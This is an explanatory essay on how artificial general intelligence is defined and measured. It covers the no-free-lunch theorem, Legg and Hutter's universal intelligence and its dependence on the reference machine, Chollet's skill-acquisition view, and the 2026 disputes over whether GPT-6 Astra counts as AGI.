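A better argument for LeCun is that people can't learn to do some whole kinds of task well. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats use to hunt in the dark. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, but none could catch a moth that way.

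Hassabis's point about computability is true in one sense. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program's instructions, like Turing's "paper machine", so anyone patient enough could beat Carlsen by following a chess program. But if the program examines a million positions before each move, and each one takes a minute by hand, a single move will take nearly two years. A cheap laptop can also run any program with enough time and memory, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Hassabis makes the stronger claim that brains can learn anything computable, but someone who can follow any program can't necessarily discover it.

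Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with limited memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. A simple count supports this. If a doctor asks each patient 50 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^50 possible combinations of answers, or about a thousand trillion. A rule for deciding whom to treat must specify whether each combination calls for treatment. Storing a rule with no pattern would take about a thousand trillion bits, more than ten times the 10^14 bits that Choi estimates for a human brain. Nearly all possible rules have no pattern, so nobody could ever learn them.

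But no doctor would want to learn such a rule, because it is a list of unrelated verdicts. Whether a patient with a fever needs treatment might depend on his shoe size. Useful medical rules are much shorter. Our inability to learn most possible rules is therefore a serious limit only if some of the rules we can't learn are worth learning. Those for a few kinds of problem that people do badly probably are, such as predicting the shape into which a protein will fold.

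LeCun is right that human intelligence doesn't extend to all computable problems, and Hassabis doesn't claim that it could within a human lifetime. If general intelligence means competence across many kinds of mental task, including new ones, people have it. But this definition still requires someone to decide which kinds of task count.

### No free lunch

LeCun's side also relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. According to the version for learning, all prediction methods do equally well on cases outside their training data when results are averaged over every possible problem.

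Suppose a postman has three houses on his round. He finds out whether each of the first two has a dog, and has to guess about the third. There are eight possible arrangements of dogs. The table compares guessing that the third house is like the second with guessing that it is the opposite.

| House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | Guess "same as house 2" | Guess "opposite of house 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
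| Dog | Dog | Dog | Right | Wrong |
| Dog | Dog | None | Wrong | Right |
| Dog | None | Dog | Wrong | Right |
| Dog | None | None | Right | Wrong |
| None | Dog | Dog | Right | Wrong |
| None | Dog | None | Wrong | Right |
| None | None | Dog | Wrong | Right |
| None | None | None | Right | Wrong |

Each method is right four times out of eight, and no method could do better. Whatever the postman finds at the first two houses, two arrangements are still possible, one with a dog at the third house and one without, and his guess is right in exactly one of them. There are four possible combinations at the first two houses, so he is right exactly four times in all.

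Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at everything, and that definitions of AGI which demand this are not feasible. The theorem supports that conclusion, but it gives all eight arrangements equal weight, and on real streets some arrangements are more likely than others. Suppose that dogs are popular in some streets and banned in others, so that there is a 40 per cent chance of three dogs and a 40 per cent chance of none, with the other six arrangements sharing the remaining 20 per cent equally. A postman who guesses "same as house 2" will be right 87 per cent of the time, and one who guesses the opposite will be right 13 per cent of the time.

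Goldblum and colleagues make this reply for machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks tend to favor that kind of structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them. A trillion random digits usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves.

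Almost all strings are like the random one. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string of 0s and 1s in 500 can have a program even ten bits shorter than itself. If we chose the colour of every dot in a picture at random, we would get something like the static on an old television, and we could repeat this for a lifetime without getting a face. But the pictures people want computers to recognise are of things like faces. Goldblum and colleagues point out that on data with low complexity, a preference for simple answers is enough for learning.

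The theorem still shows that nothing can learn without making assumptions, and that assumptions which help with some problems must hurt with others. A general learner is one whose assumptions suit a wide range of problems, so we can't call a system general without having some range in mind. But the theorem allows a system to learn French without getting worse at chess, because the problems on which it does worse may all be random noise.

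Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that each task needs its own share. A child who spends a year learning to read can then read millions of books without having spent part of that year on each one. Dhar and colleagues argue that learning several related tasks together can improve the guarantees about performance on new ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure may help one another, but stress that other tasks compete for space in the same network. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

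### Universal intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with "universal intelligence". The latter phrase comes from an attempt by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to define intelligence for any possible machine. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

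An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head, which will be right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game or problem fits this framework, because we can reward the agent for whatever we want it to do. We teach a dog tricks the same way, without explaining the goal.

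Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set called E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never be more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

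The agent's score is therefore a weighted sum of its results in every environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

Legg and Hutter couldn't give all environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many and the total would not be finite. They gave simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. We prefer 10 because "add 2 each time" is simpler.

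*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights do amount to an assumption about which worlds matter. They also protect the measure from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Legg and Hutter say doesn't apply because they don't weight all environments equally.

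The measure ranks some simple agents as we would expect. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. One that keeps a record of which actions have brought reward scores higher, and one that also remembers more of its past and plans two steps ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, scores lower than the simple record-keeper, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

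Legg and Hutter are unsure how much universal intelligence people have. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, and they suggest that some learning programs might have as much universal intelligence as we do, or more. So their definition doesn't assume that people have a lot of it. This also supports Hassabis's distinction, since a person could have low universal intelligence and still be general in the ordinary sense.

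Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of everything. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that we can approach the right answer without ever being sure how close we are. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, though they can only check for some patterns. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. A company that trains its model for particular benchmarks does something similar.

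### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on which computer will run it. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. If a language has a built-in command for drawing mazes, a program for a maze will be short. If it has one for dealing cards instead, a card game may take fewer instructions than a maze.

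For example, suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and two agents, a mapper and a gambler. The mapper's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in the card game. The gambler's is 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. On the first reference machine, the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On the second machine, the lengths are swapped.

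| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | 0.9/4 + 0.3/32 = 0.234 | 0.9/32 + 0.3/4 = 0.103 |
| Gambler | 0.4/4 + 0.8/32 = 0.125 | 0.4/32 + 0.8/4 = 0.213 |

The mapper is almost twice as intelligent as the gambler on the first machine and about half as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed. Here the weights come from a computer, but the problem is the same as when people disagree about how much written and physical tasks should count.

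Legg and Hutter knew about this. They point out that each machine can run the other's programs if we add a translator, so switching machines can't lengthen the shortest program by more than the translator's length. That is good enough for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity. If a string's shortest program is a billion bits long, a 100-bit translator hardly matters. But in the formula for universal intelligence, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so 100 bits could change the weight by a factor of 2^100, which is more than 10^30.

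They expected, but didn't prove, that the effect would be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple. That is plausible for an agent that copes well with nearly every simple environment, because it will do well whichever ones count most.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter studied what a bad choice of reference machine could do to AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence, provided that the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

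They used a slightly different version of the measure, which covers a somewhat larger class of environments and gives less weight to later rewards. For this version they proved three things about changing the machine:

- For any version of the measure, there is another reference machine such that AIXI, if we build it with that machine, gets a score as close as we like to the lowest possible.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine for the measure that gives it a score as close as we like to 0, while the best agents score close to 1.
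- For any agent that a computer could run, there is a reference machine for the measure that gives it a score as close as we like to the highest possible. This includes an agent that does nothing.

To see how AIXI can score close to 0, suppose its first move is to go left. We can describe an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that goes left first, and gives full reward forever after any other first move. We can then choose a reference machine on which this environment's program is so short that the environment carries 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI will score at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by going right will score at least 0.999.

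The other proofs use an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular set of habits, but never rewards it again if it breaks one. If AIXI starts out almost convinced that it is in such an environment, it will keep to the habits as long as it expects some reward from them, so it may never discover that breaking them would have been harmless. Leike and Hutter call this conviction dogmatic. Similarly, a child who believes that swimming after lunch is fatal may keep the belief for life because she never tests it.

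They also proved, without using a reference machine, that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, we can describe an environment that leads them to the point where their actions differ, then rewards whichever one we choose forever and gives the other nothing. We therefore can't avoid choosing weights by comparing agents this way across all computable environments. Comparisons that hold whatever the weights, such as ranking an adult above a toddler, are possible only because we leave some environments out.

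These theorems show that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show that every pair of reasonable machines will disagree, or that a machine chosen without AIXI in mind would rank an idle agent first.

### Looking for a fair machine

The obvious objection is that these machines are rigged. Leike and Hutter say we should consider them unnatural, and hope their results will help people find a natural one. But it is hard to say what "natural" means. One suggestion is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard. This rule may also exclude fewer rigged machines than one would expect. To make AIXI keep to its habits whenever it expects them to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. A translator in the other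 direction has to include a description of the habits, but that can also be short if the habit is simple, such as doing nothing.

Markus Müller tried to remove the choice altogether. He imagined a process that moves at random from one machine to another and is more likely to make a move if the translator is short. If some division of the process's time between the machines stayed the same from step to step, those shares would be natural weights for the machines, but no such division exists.

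Another reply is to add conditions that any fair measure should meet. Leike and Hutter mention that one natural condition would be that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. One way to meet it would be to pair every environment with an equally important twin that has the opposite rewards. The trap for agents that go left would then have a twin for agents that go right, and the two would cancel out. This would remove the crudest rigging, but not necessarily all of it.

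The problem may instead be that AIXI doesn't explore enough. At least one agent that explores more is certain to approach the best possible results eventually, on average over time, whichever reference machine we choose. Approaching those results could therefore be a standard of intelligence that doesn't depend on the machine. But an agent can meet this standard by entering a trap it can't escape, because the best results possible from then on are very poor. To explore enough, an agent must also take actions that it predicts are very likely to be dangerous or extremely harmful, which few people would call intelligent.

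Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. A relative measure can still be useful. If a program scored higher than its predecessor on approximations of the formula using a dozen simple machines, which different people had proposed for other purposes, it would be strange to call the ranking arbitrary. But this would be evidence about those machines, and we would have to explain why we chose them.

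### Learning quickly

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, prefers to state which tasks he has in mind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. High skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge or adding practice.

If two people become equally good at a new card game, one after three hands and the other after a thousand, then on Chollet's definition the first learned more intelligently. But she deserves less credit if she had already spent years playing an almost identical game. Chollet therefore allows for experience and for priors, which are whatever the system knew at the start. He also allows for how hard it is to generalise from what the system has practised to the new task, since a small variation on a familiar game is easy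 to learn.

Chollet defines intelligence only relative to a particular range of tasks, which he calls its scope. He concludes that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it knowledge similar to what people start with. A child who sees a new puzzle already knows about objects and counting, so we would learn little from comparing her with a program that doesn't. But if bats designed the puzzles, they might set problems about echoes, assume that everyone can tell a moth from a leaf by its sound, and find that humans learn slowly. Chollet could accept this, because he agrees that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

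Aguilera Briones worries that this approach may be too narrow in practice. A benchmark of abstract puzzles may measure only skill at abstract puzzles, even if the system has never seen those particular ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, supports the definition but expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence is efficient learning. A wise old judge who learns slowly might be a counterexample.

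Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. That is a good objection to counting brain size or computing power, but Chollet is mainly concerned with how much knowledge and practice a learner needs. A rat that learned algebra from two examples would seem more intelligent than a person who needed two hundred. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, also gives faster learners higher scores, because an agent that learns sooner usually collects more reward.

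Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure how fast a system learns, but they object to calling the result general and to using humans as the benchmark. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. This definition still refers to humans three times, which is odd for a proposal meant to drop the human standard. They also leave others to decide which tasks are useful, though they presumably mean useful to humans.

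### Relative to a mix of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the word "AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how the results are scored, and how much time, memory and computation the system may use. The paper then lists nine requirements, including breadth, learning from limited practice and knowing how likely it is to be right. Breadth, for example, requires the system to reach a certain score on all but a small share of the tasks.

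Majumdar proves that a system can meet the requirements for one mix of tasks and fail them for another. This is unsurprising, because his proof compares a mix containing only a task the system does well with a mix containing only a task it does badly. Nobody who calls a model general has a one-task mix in mind, and the proof doesn't show that two broad and sensible mixes would give different results.

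He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can stop a system from being an AGI, but his proof doesn't support this. Suppose an AGI is allowed to fail up to 5 per cent of the time. If a system fails none of the tasks in the original mix, we would have to replace more than 5 per cent of the mix with tasks it fails to push it over the limit. If it already failed 2 per cent of the time, we would have to replace just over 3 per cent. A tiny change is enough only if the system was already close to the limit.

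Another of his theorems shows that, for any finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible mixes of those tasks is its score on its worst task. So if a system does well at every task on the list, it does well in every mix, and we only have to agree on the list, not on how much each task matters. This makes the theorem more useful than he suggests, since he infers from it that no notion of AGI can be independent of the mix.

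Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI, and that an AGI therefore can't reliably certify itself. Similar limits apply to almost any interesting question about what programs do. But programmers still check particular programs, and a buyer who wants to know whether a model can do her accounts doesn't need a method that works for every possible model.

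### What any definition has to choose

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. For the last three, someone has to decide what is important or which humans to ask. "Anything at all" requires a choice too, because we have to give some problems more weight than others to tell better learners from worse ones. If every possible problem gets equal weight, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that all learners perform equally well on average.

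Dhar and colleagues try to avoid using a fixed list of tasks. They define a model's generality as its average performance over an environment of tasks, which can change as people find new uses for AI. But they still need a "diverse and representative sample" of tasks, which requires choosing the larger set of tasks it should represent. A sample of office workers' daily tasks would differ from a sample of nurses' tasks.

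They also suggest a measure based on difficulty. We arrange tasks from easy to hard and see how widely a model's successes are spread along the line. The less spread out they are, the more general we call the model. The idea is that a general system should solve every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. But under this formula, a model that solves every problem up to difficulty 1, and none beyond, is about 32 times as general as one that solves every problem up to difficulty 10, even though the second can do everything the first can.

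A definition can therefore avoid mentioning humans, as universal intelligence does, but none of these definitions avoids choosing tasks or weights. The no-free-lunch theorem suggests that no definition could. Platonism about intelligence requires one choice to be correct regardless of what anyone cares about. A natural reference machine might determine that choice, but nobody has found one.

Bats and people care about different things, but they live in the same world, where objects fall, food rots and most things stay roughly where they were a second ago. A system good at learning such patterns might do well on tasks that matter to either, so the differences in what they care about don't show that "intelligence" is only a label.

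## Why the same AI systems are and are not called AGI

People can agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence, because they judge it on different tasks or weight the tasks differently. This seems to have happened at least twice in 2026. In February, four academics argued in Nature that language models already had human-level intelligence. In September, two technology executives said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Critics quickly rejected both claims.

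We can tell whether a dispute is about facts or about a word by asking whether more facts would end it. If two friends argue about whether a restaurant is expensive, they may settle it by checking the menu. But if both have read the menu and only one thinks £30 is a lot for dinner, they are arguing about what to call expensive.

### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth (ability in several fields) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

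Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They think leading models have reached the first two. Researchers at the same university had already found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

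The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever best explains what we observe. If every roof and garden in the street is wet in the morning, we conclude that it rained, although a neighbour with a hose could have wet them. We judge other people's intelligence similarly, from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines by the same kind of evidence, and think there is more of it for leading models than we usually require for a person.

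The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that anyone inferring intelligence from behaviour must use everything they know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but she should look harder if she knows people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin adds that an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table isn't intelligent, so good output is never enough by itself to show intelligence.

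He is right that the source matters, because it helps us predict how a system will do on the next task. We learn less from a correct exam answer when it comes from a model that has read thousands of past papers than when it comes from a pupil who has read none. But if general intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, how a system produces its answers isn't part of the definition.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition seems to change partway through. Chen and colleagues start by defining intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics object that AI lacks a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for one biased towards humans. Story replies that an alien who could only talk by radio might be intelligent and still fail their definition, because it couldn't control limbs as a human mind does. Chen and colleagues could leave movement off the list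 of cognitive tasks, but then they would have to defend the shorter list.

Chen and colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence. They acknowledge that some people deny this, but set the denial aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Yann LeCun is one of those people. Chen's summary, which Johnson quotes, is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Someone who agrees with LeCun could accept that sentence and conclude that neither humans nor current LLMs have general intelligence.

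They think Turing would have shared their assumption. Turing showed that one computing machine can do the work of any other if we give it a description of that machine, but the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have thought of intelligence as universal in the same way.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two terms may suggest different things. We say a bus driver has general intelligence without expecting her to do the work of an entire office, but many people do expect that of AGI.

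### The reply

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition of AGI. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in many environments, including new ones, and that high marks on well-known tests are poor evidence of this. Developers often train models for such tests, and the models may then do badly in real situations that differ only modestly from the test.

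They also argue that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

This is probably the best evidence in the reply, because it identifies cases where a difference in process leads to a difference in behaviour. Researchers on either side could also test it by showing a newer model the same thin evidence and seeing whether it holds back.

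Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. That forecast covers the whole economy and depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do, so even very capable AI could add little to productivity if firms made little use of it.

The history of the term doesn't settle the argument. Musser's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, traces it to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997 and reports that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim in 2023. Musser also writes that people in the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after every advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading companies now want to remove it.

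### What people said about Astra

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people looking back may decide AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. He also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it profits from excitement about AI. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

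The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) confirms that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold, so to check their claims we have to supply one ourselves. The society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, and found that none was generally accepted. For some tests there was no direct evidence about Astra. For Turing's game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

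The society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. When the society wrote, the proof still needed independent scrutiny. If it is correct, we learn a lot about OpenAI's research but less about the product Brockman was describing.

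### Two scores on the same games

Astra has two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model remembers.

The 62.7 per cent came from the standard harness, in which a model writes notes, chooses which to carry forward, and has only those notes as a record of its earlier reasoning. The 99.9 per cent came from a second harness with OpenAI-designed memory features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

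TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the second harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is the fairer comparison and still a very large improvement.

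OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher score to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Nobody disputes that Astra got both scores, so the argument is about which one to use. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same help. But someone comparing Astra with people might prefer the other harness, since human players remember their own reasoning between moves.

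ARC Prize also compared how many actions people and Astra needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

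ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its definition, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence, requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that. They have fixed rules and definite goals, while someone learning to run a shop has to cope with customers who change their minds. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize said that full marks would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing Astra's score.

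### Three definitions applied to Astra

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to be highly autonomous and outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several steps and programs, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work. These scores don't measure how well people would do on the same tasks, so they can't show that Astra outperforms them.

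In outside tests, the firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra was better than Sol at long office projects but worse on a set of tasks from 44 occupations. The two models tied at 61 on the firm's overall index. The firm replaced that version of the index the next day with one that had harder tasks, so the tie is a poor guide to Astra's present rank.

4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* defends this sort of definition by comparing AGI to a word processor. Processing words isn't a single ability, and typewriters could already do part of it. But everyone knows what product the phrase refers to, and that product transformed office work without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. The blogger has some sympathy for the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning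 things released. But he thinks "AGI" could name a product that does enough mental work to replace most of the people now paid to do it.

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI compare a system with people who are skilled at each task, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the comparison is with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. A "competent" AGI performs at the level of the median skilled person, and an "expert" AGI at the level of the 90th percentile. The 2025 update of DeepMind's paper still placed AI at a lower level, "emerging AGI". That was before Astra, but ARC Prize's results can't show that Astra has reached a higher level, because ARC Prize didn't select its human players for skill.

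The labels are confusing because two journalists could draw opposite conclusions from the same rating. One who reads that a model is an "emerging AGI" could reasonably write that AGI exists, while a colleague who is waiting for "competent AGI" could write that it doesn't.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a version of the hierarchy of human abilities that most psychologists accept. From it they take ten abilities:

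- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. A system could score 90 per cent by getting full marks for everything except storing memories, even if it couldn't remember from one day to the next whom it had worked with.

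*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the same scores, using the generalised mean:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each x is the score for one ability, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. If a system scores 90 for one ability and 10 for another, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50, when p is 1. The result approaches 30 as p approaches 0, and it is 18 when p is −1. The proposed measure combines the results for a range of values of p. The same GPT-5 answers score about 24 per cent on this measure and, according to the paper, 58 per cent on the ordinary average.

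The published scores for the ten abilities cover GPT-4 and GPT-5, and we can't work out Astra's total from its other results. Testers would also have to decide whether to count memory that the surrounding software provides, the same choice that separates the two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

| Definition | Who Astra has to match or beat | What the evidence shows | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
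| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | No demonstration that it qualifies | People and Astra doing the same jobs |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Skilled people, at many non-physical tasks | Probably at least "emerging"; "competent" not shown | Comparisons with skilled people in many fields |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, in ten abilities | Total unknown | A score for each ability, especially memory |

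None of the three clearly supports Brockman, mainly because nobody has published the comparisons they require, so better evidence could change this.

### Which disagreements more evidence would settle

Some of the disagreement in 2026 was about facts we could check, such as whether Astra can do an accountant's job for a month, or how far its scores fall when a test changes slightly. Even some published scores were uncertain. According to TNW, Fortune magazine found that OpenAI had altered five figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. Astra's published rate of false statements on one test changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and then back. OpenAI said that most test results vary by a few points depending on the set-up and the run. Independent testers could reduce this doubt by publishing their methods.

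Other disagreements would remain no matter how much the systems were tested. Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning doesn't count against a model, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who needed a single year. ARC Prize's definition, however, requires efficient learning. The researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed, likewise thinks that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. All of them know that language models train on vast amounts of text, but they disagree about whether needing that much counts against a model.

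Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a model drafts contracts better than most well-educated adults but worse than most lawyers. On that task, it would meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues but fall short of DeepMind's "competent" level. Testing it on more contracts would not change either result.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of changing his standard. Marcus had helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, some of which Forrester thinks would require superintelligence. The criticism is fair if Marcus treats the ten tasks as the minimum for AGI. But according to AGI Society, he and Miles Brundage proposed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality, and a system could have general intelligence without succeeding at eight.

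The timing suggests that much of the disagreement comes from people using different criteria for AGI. Agüera y Arcas said in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, and Chen and colleagues said the same seven months before Astra's release. Marcus said that earlier models were not AGI, and he did not change his answer after Astra. If they had disagreed mainly about what models could do, such large improvements should have changed more minds. This fits Aguilera Briones's view of AGI as a contested concept, but it is weak evidence, because people who have taken a public position often stick to it.

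### When money depended on the word

For several years, "AGI" was also a term in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

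The charter's definition was too vague to decide a question like that. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A program that wasn't very intelligent could meet this financial test if it had enough paying customers.

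Microsoft (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. A good deal depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer that technology to developers, lasted until AGI.
- The companies' agreement to share revenue lasted until the panel verified AGI.
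- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 in any case, and included models developed after AGI.

The announcement didn't say how the contract defined AGI, but under any definition the experts would have had to judge systems that are very good at some tasks and poor at others. One panel might have accepted Astra's score with OpenAI's memory features, while another might have insisted on the standard harness, so the choice of software could have ended the revenue agreement between the two companies.

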